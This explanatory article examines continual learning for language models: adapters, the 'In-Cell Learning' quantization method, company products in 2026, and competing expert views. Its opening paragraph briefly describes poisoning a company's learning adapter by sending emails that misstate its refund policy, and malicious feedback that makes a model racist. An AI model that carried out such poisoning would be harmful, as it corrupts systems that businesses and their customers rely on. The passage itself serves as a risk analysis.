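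Users can also do harm if a model learns from them. Transformer points out that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. Separate adapters would confine most of the damage to the attacker's own copy. But if a company's adapter learned from incoming email, an outsider could try to corrupt it by sending 50 messages that misstate the company's refund policy. A frozen model with external memory could store the same false claims, but an operator can read and delete them.

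Private information is also harder to control when it is stored in weights. If a law firm trains one adapter on all its cases, the model may reveal one client's terms while drafting a contract for another. Document search software can check whether a user has permission to see each document, but an adapter makes every fact it holds available to anyone who uses it. Jessy Lin, Engram's other founder on the podcast, gives privacy as one reason for training separate models. Another is that two companies may want the same task done in different ways.

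When a learning system goes wrong, its operator also has to find out which update caused the failure. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that systems with several parts learning in parallel can become "really hard to control", because nobody knows which part is causing the mistakes.

These problems would arise even without transformers or token prediction. A household robot built on LeCun's architecture would also learn private facts and could learn from a malicious visitor, and its maker would have to test it again after it changed. A company might therefore freeze a model that could keep learning.

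### Hiding new knowledge in rounding errors

Certification complicates updates because a hospital that approves a model approves a specific file, and an ordinary update to the weights produces a different one. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add knowledge to a model while keeping the approved file exactly recoverable.

Their method uses the gaps that rounding leaves. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in four bits, which allow only 16 different values. Suppose that the allowed values near a certain weight are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the file stores 0.3. Anything between 0.25 and 0.35 would round to that value, so the weight can move within this interval, its cell, without changing the file. The model in use has the weight

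stored weight + M × tanh(s × u)

where M is the distance to the edge of the cell (0.05 here), s is a scaling factor and u is this weight's entry in a low-rank update like LoRA's. The function tanh always gives a number between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell. If s × u is 0.7, tanh gives about 0.6 and the weight becomes 0.33. Rounding turns it back into 0.3, and rounding every weight restores the original file.

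The cells can hold a useful amount of information. Liu and colleagues added 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts to published four-bit versions of the open-weight models Qwen3 and Gemma. Without looking anything up, the updated models also correctly answered 78% to 88% of the questions about obscure facts that the released versions had got wrong.

However, the certificate does not cover the model's behavior after an update. Liu and colleagues say that the updated model behaves differently and that they do not claim the original tests still apply to it. The operator still has a certified version to return to and a known limit on how far each weight can move.

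An ordinary adapter also leaves the original file untouched, so being able to undo an update is not new. The stronger argument for using the cells is that confining an update to them causes less forgetting on unrelated text than using the same adapter unconfined. This was true in all 16 runs where training had converged and the two could be compared.

They also taught an eight-billion-parameter model six tasks in a row, training it on earlier tasks along with each new one. After every second task, they rounded the updated weights to make a new file with fresh room in its cells. In two runs, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But it got worse at learning new tasks, and its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over the first run and from 0.82 to 0.45 over the second. Learning the six tasks also lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test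 of common sense, by 13.7 points.

Liu and colleagues estimate from their experiments on a smaller model that one file can absorb only about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as it learns from its first task, so continued learning eventually requires new files. Each new file is a different release, which a hospital would have to approve again. The method makes a limited series of updates easier to audit and reverse, but it does not remove the need for testing or prevent the loss of plasticity.

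### What companies offered in late 2026

The best-known assistants adapt to each user mainly through stored text. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents a frontier model with "Active Memory", which keeps track of what matters to a user. A model with frozen weights can do this using saved notes, so the feature is not evidence that the weights change.

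Some companies let customers change the weights, but through a separate training job rather than during use. In January 2026, Transformer reported that customers of Google's Vertex AI platform could adapt Gemini with LoRA. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve version of this service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI evidently knows how to change a model's weights for a customer, so the withdrawal is a product decision rather than a technical limit.

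Cursor remains the clearest example of a deployed model that keeps learning, but all its users share the same updated model. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer because users will judge finished work rather than single edits.

Engram comes closest to giving each organization its own weights. It trains adapters on top of existing transformers, usually open-weight ones because it needs access to the weights. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram launched with $98 million in funding and is developing products with Notion and the legal AI company Harvey, while its work on Microsoft 365 is still a pilot. Biderman says that deciding what to put in the weights and what to leave in documents is an unsolved problem. Lin says everyone is still waiting for a teachable AI intern that really improves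 over time.

As of early December 2026, none of these products is known to have both the abilities of a leading model and weights that keep changing for each user.

### How much would have to change

Amodei expects present methods to provide most of what his country of geniuses needs. He told Patel that pre-training and reinforcement learning give a model broad skills, and that in-context learning resembles learning on the job but is "a little weaker and a little short term". Together, he said, these "may just be enough". Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within one or two years. One idea is to use longer contexts, which he considers an engineering problem rather than a research problem.

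Patel asked when an AI video editor that had worked with him for six months would be as good as a human editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed one to three years and gave that about even odds. He pointed to programming, where customers rarely complain that a model hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel replied that a codebase works as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model that reads the codebase learns in minutes what takes a new employee months. Both points are sound, but they don't settle how much of an ordinary job can be written down.

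Patel thinks models lack a major ability, continual learning, but he doesn't expect a single breakthrough to supply it. In December 2025 he predicted that an AI company would release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He compared this to in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in late 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a serious bottleneck. Both views are compatible with continuing to use transformers.

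Some of Patel's opponents think automated AI researchers will solve the problem. He finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 weaken his argument, because AI systems that do not learn on the job solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. But a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing whether a system keeps learning for six months may take six months.

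Javed thinks the problem lies in the training algorithm, though his account suggests it persists partly because of a commercial choice. When a host of the Sequoia podcast asked whether the obstacle might just be infrastructure and privacy, he answered that it is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He says developers can do as much pre-training as they want, but he would train a new foundation model with different algorithms, such as continual backpropagation. He expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks the large companies are too tied to their products to accept that.

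Unfreezing the weights of language models would not satisfy LeCun. His main complaint is that the models do not predict the consequences of actions, so he wants a different architecture.

### Sorting the remedies by what they keep

Proposals called a "new paradigm" differ widely, so it is more useful to ask whether each one keeps the transformer, next-token prediction as a training objective, and the weights that developers have already paid to train.

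| Remedy | Transformer | Next-token training | Existing weights | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer contexts and notes | Kept | Kept | Kept, perhaps with more training | Better memory software and longer training texts |
| Engram's adapters | Kept | Kept, alongside other methods | Kept, with an addition for each team | Training continues after release |
| Cursor's updates | Kept | Kept for pre-training | Adjusted every few hours | Users' reactions become rewards |
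| Hope | Partly replaced | Kept | Reusable after conversion | Blocks update at different speeds |
| Javed and Sutton's algorithms | Can stay | Can stay | Discarded | A new training algorithm |
| LeCun's JEPA | Can stay as a component | Replaced | Discarded | Predicting summaries of observations and planning with them |

The publication Transformer presented Nested Learning, the work behind Hope, as one of Google's "new paradigms", but Bing Liu told the publication that the idea already existed and was not a breakthrough, because it probably just makes a model forget a little less. Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, said that what he had explained might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it. Hope replaces important parts of a transformer, but a developer could convert an existing model to it without starting from scratch.

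Javed's proposal is just as ambiguous. Leading companies regularly train new base models, and one could try his algorithms in its next training run while keeping the transformer and next-token prediction. Its engineers might call that a change of optimizer, but Javed calls the same change a different paradigm because no existing model could benefit and the early results would probably be worse.

An experiment could help decide between the positions. Researchers could record six months of a human video editor's work, including every correction, and give the record to three systems: a frozen model with notes, the same model with an adapter that keeps training, and a model trained from the start with Javed's algorithms. Each system would then edit new episodes. The researchers would measure how much each had improved since the first month, so that none could win just by starting out better,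 and check what each had forgotten.

If notes were enough to match the human editor's improvement, the result would favour Amodei's view. If only the adapter matched it, frozen weights would be the obstacle, but existing models could still overcome it. If both fell short and the new model succeeded, that would be good evidence for Javed's algorithmic gap. Testing LeCun's view would require a different job, such as six months of work in an unfamiliar kitchen, where success depends on predicting what happens when a robot lifts, pours or drops something.
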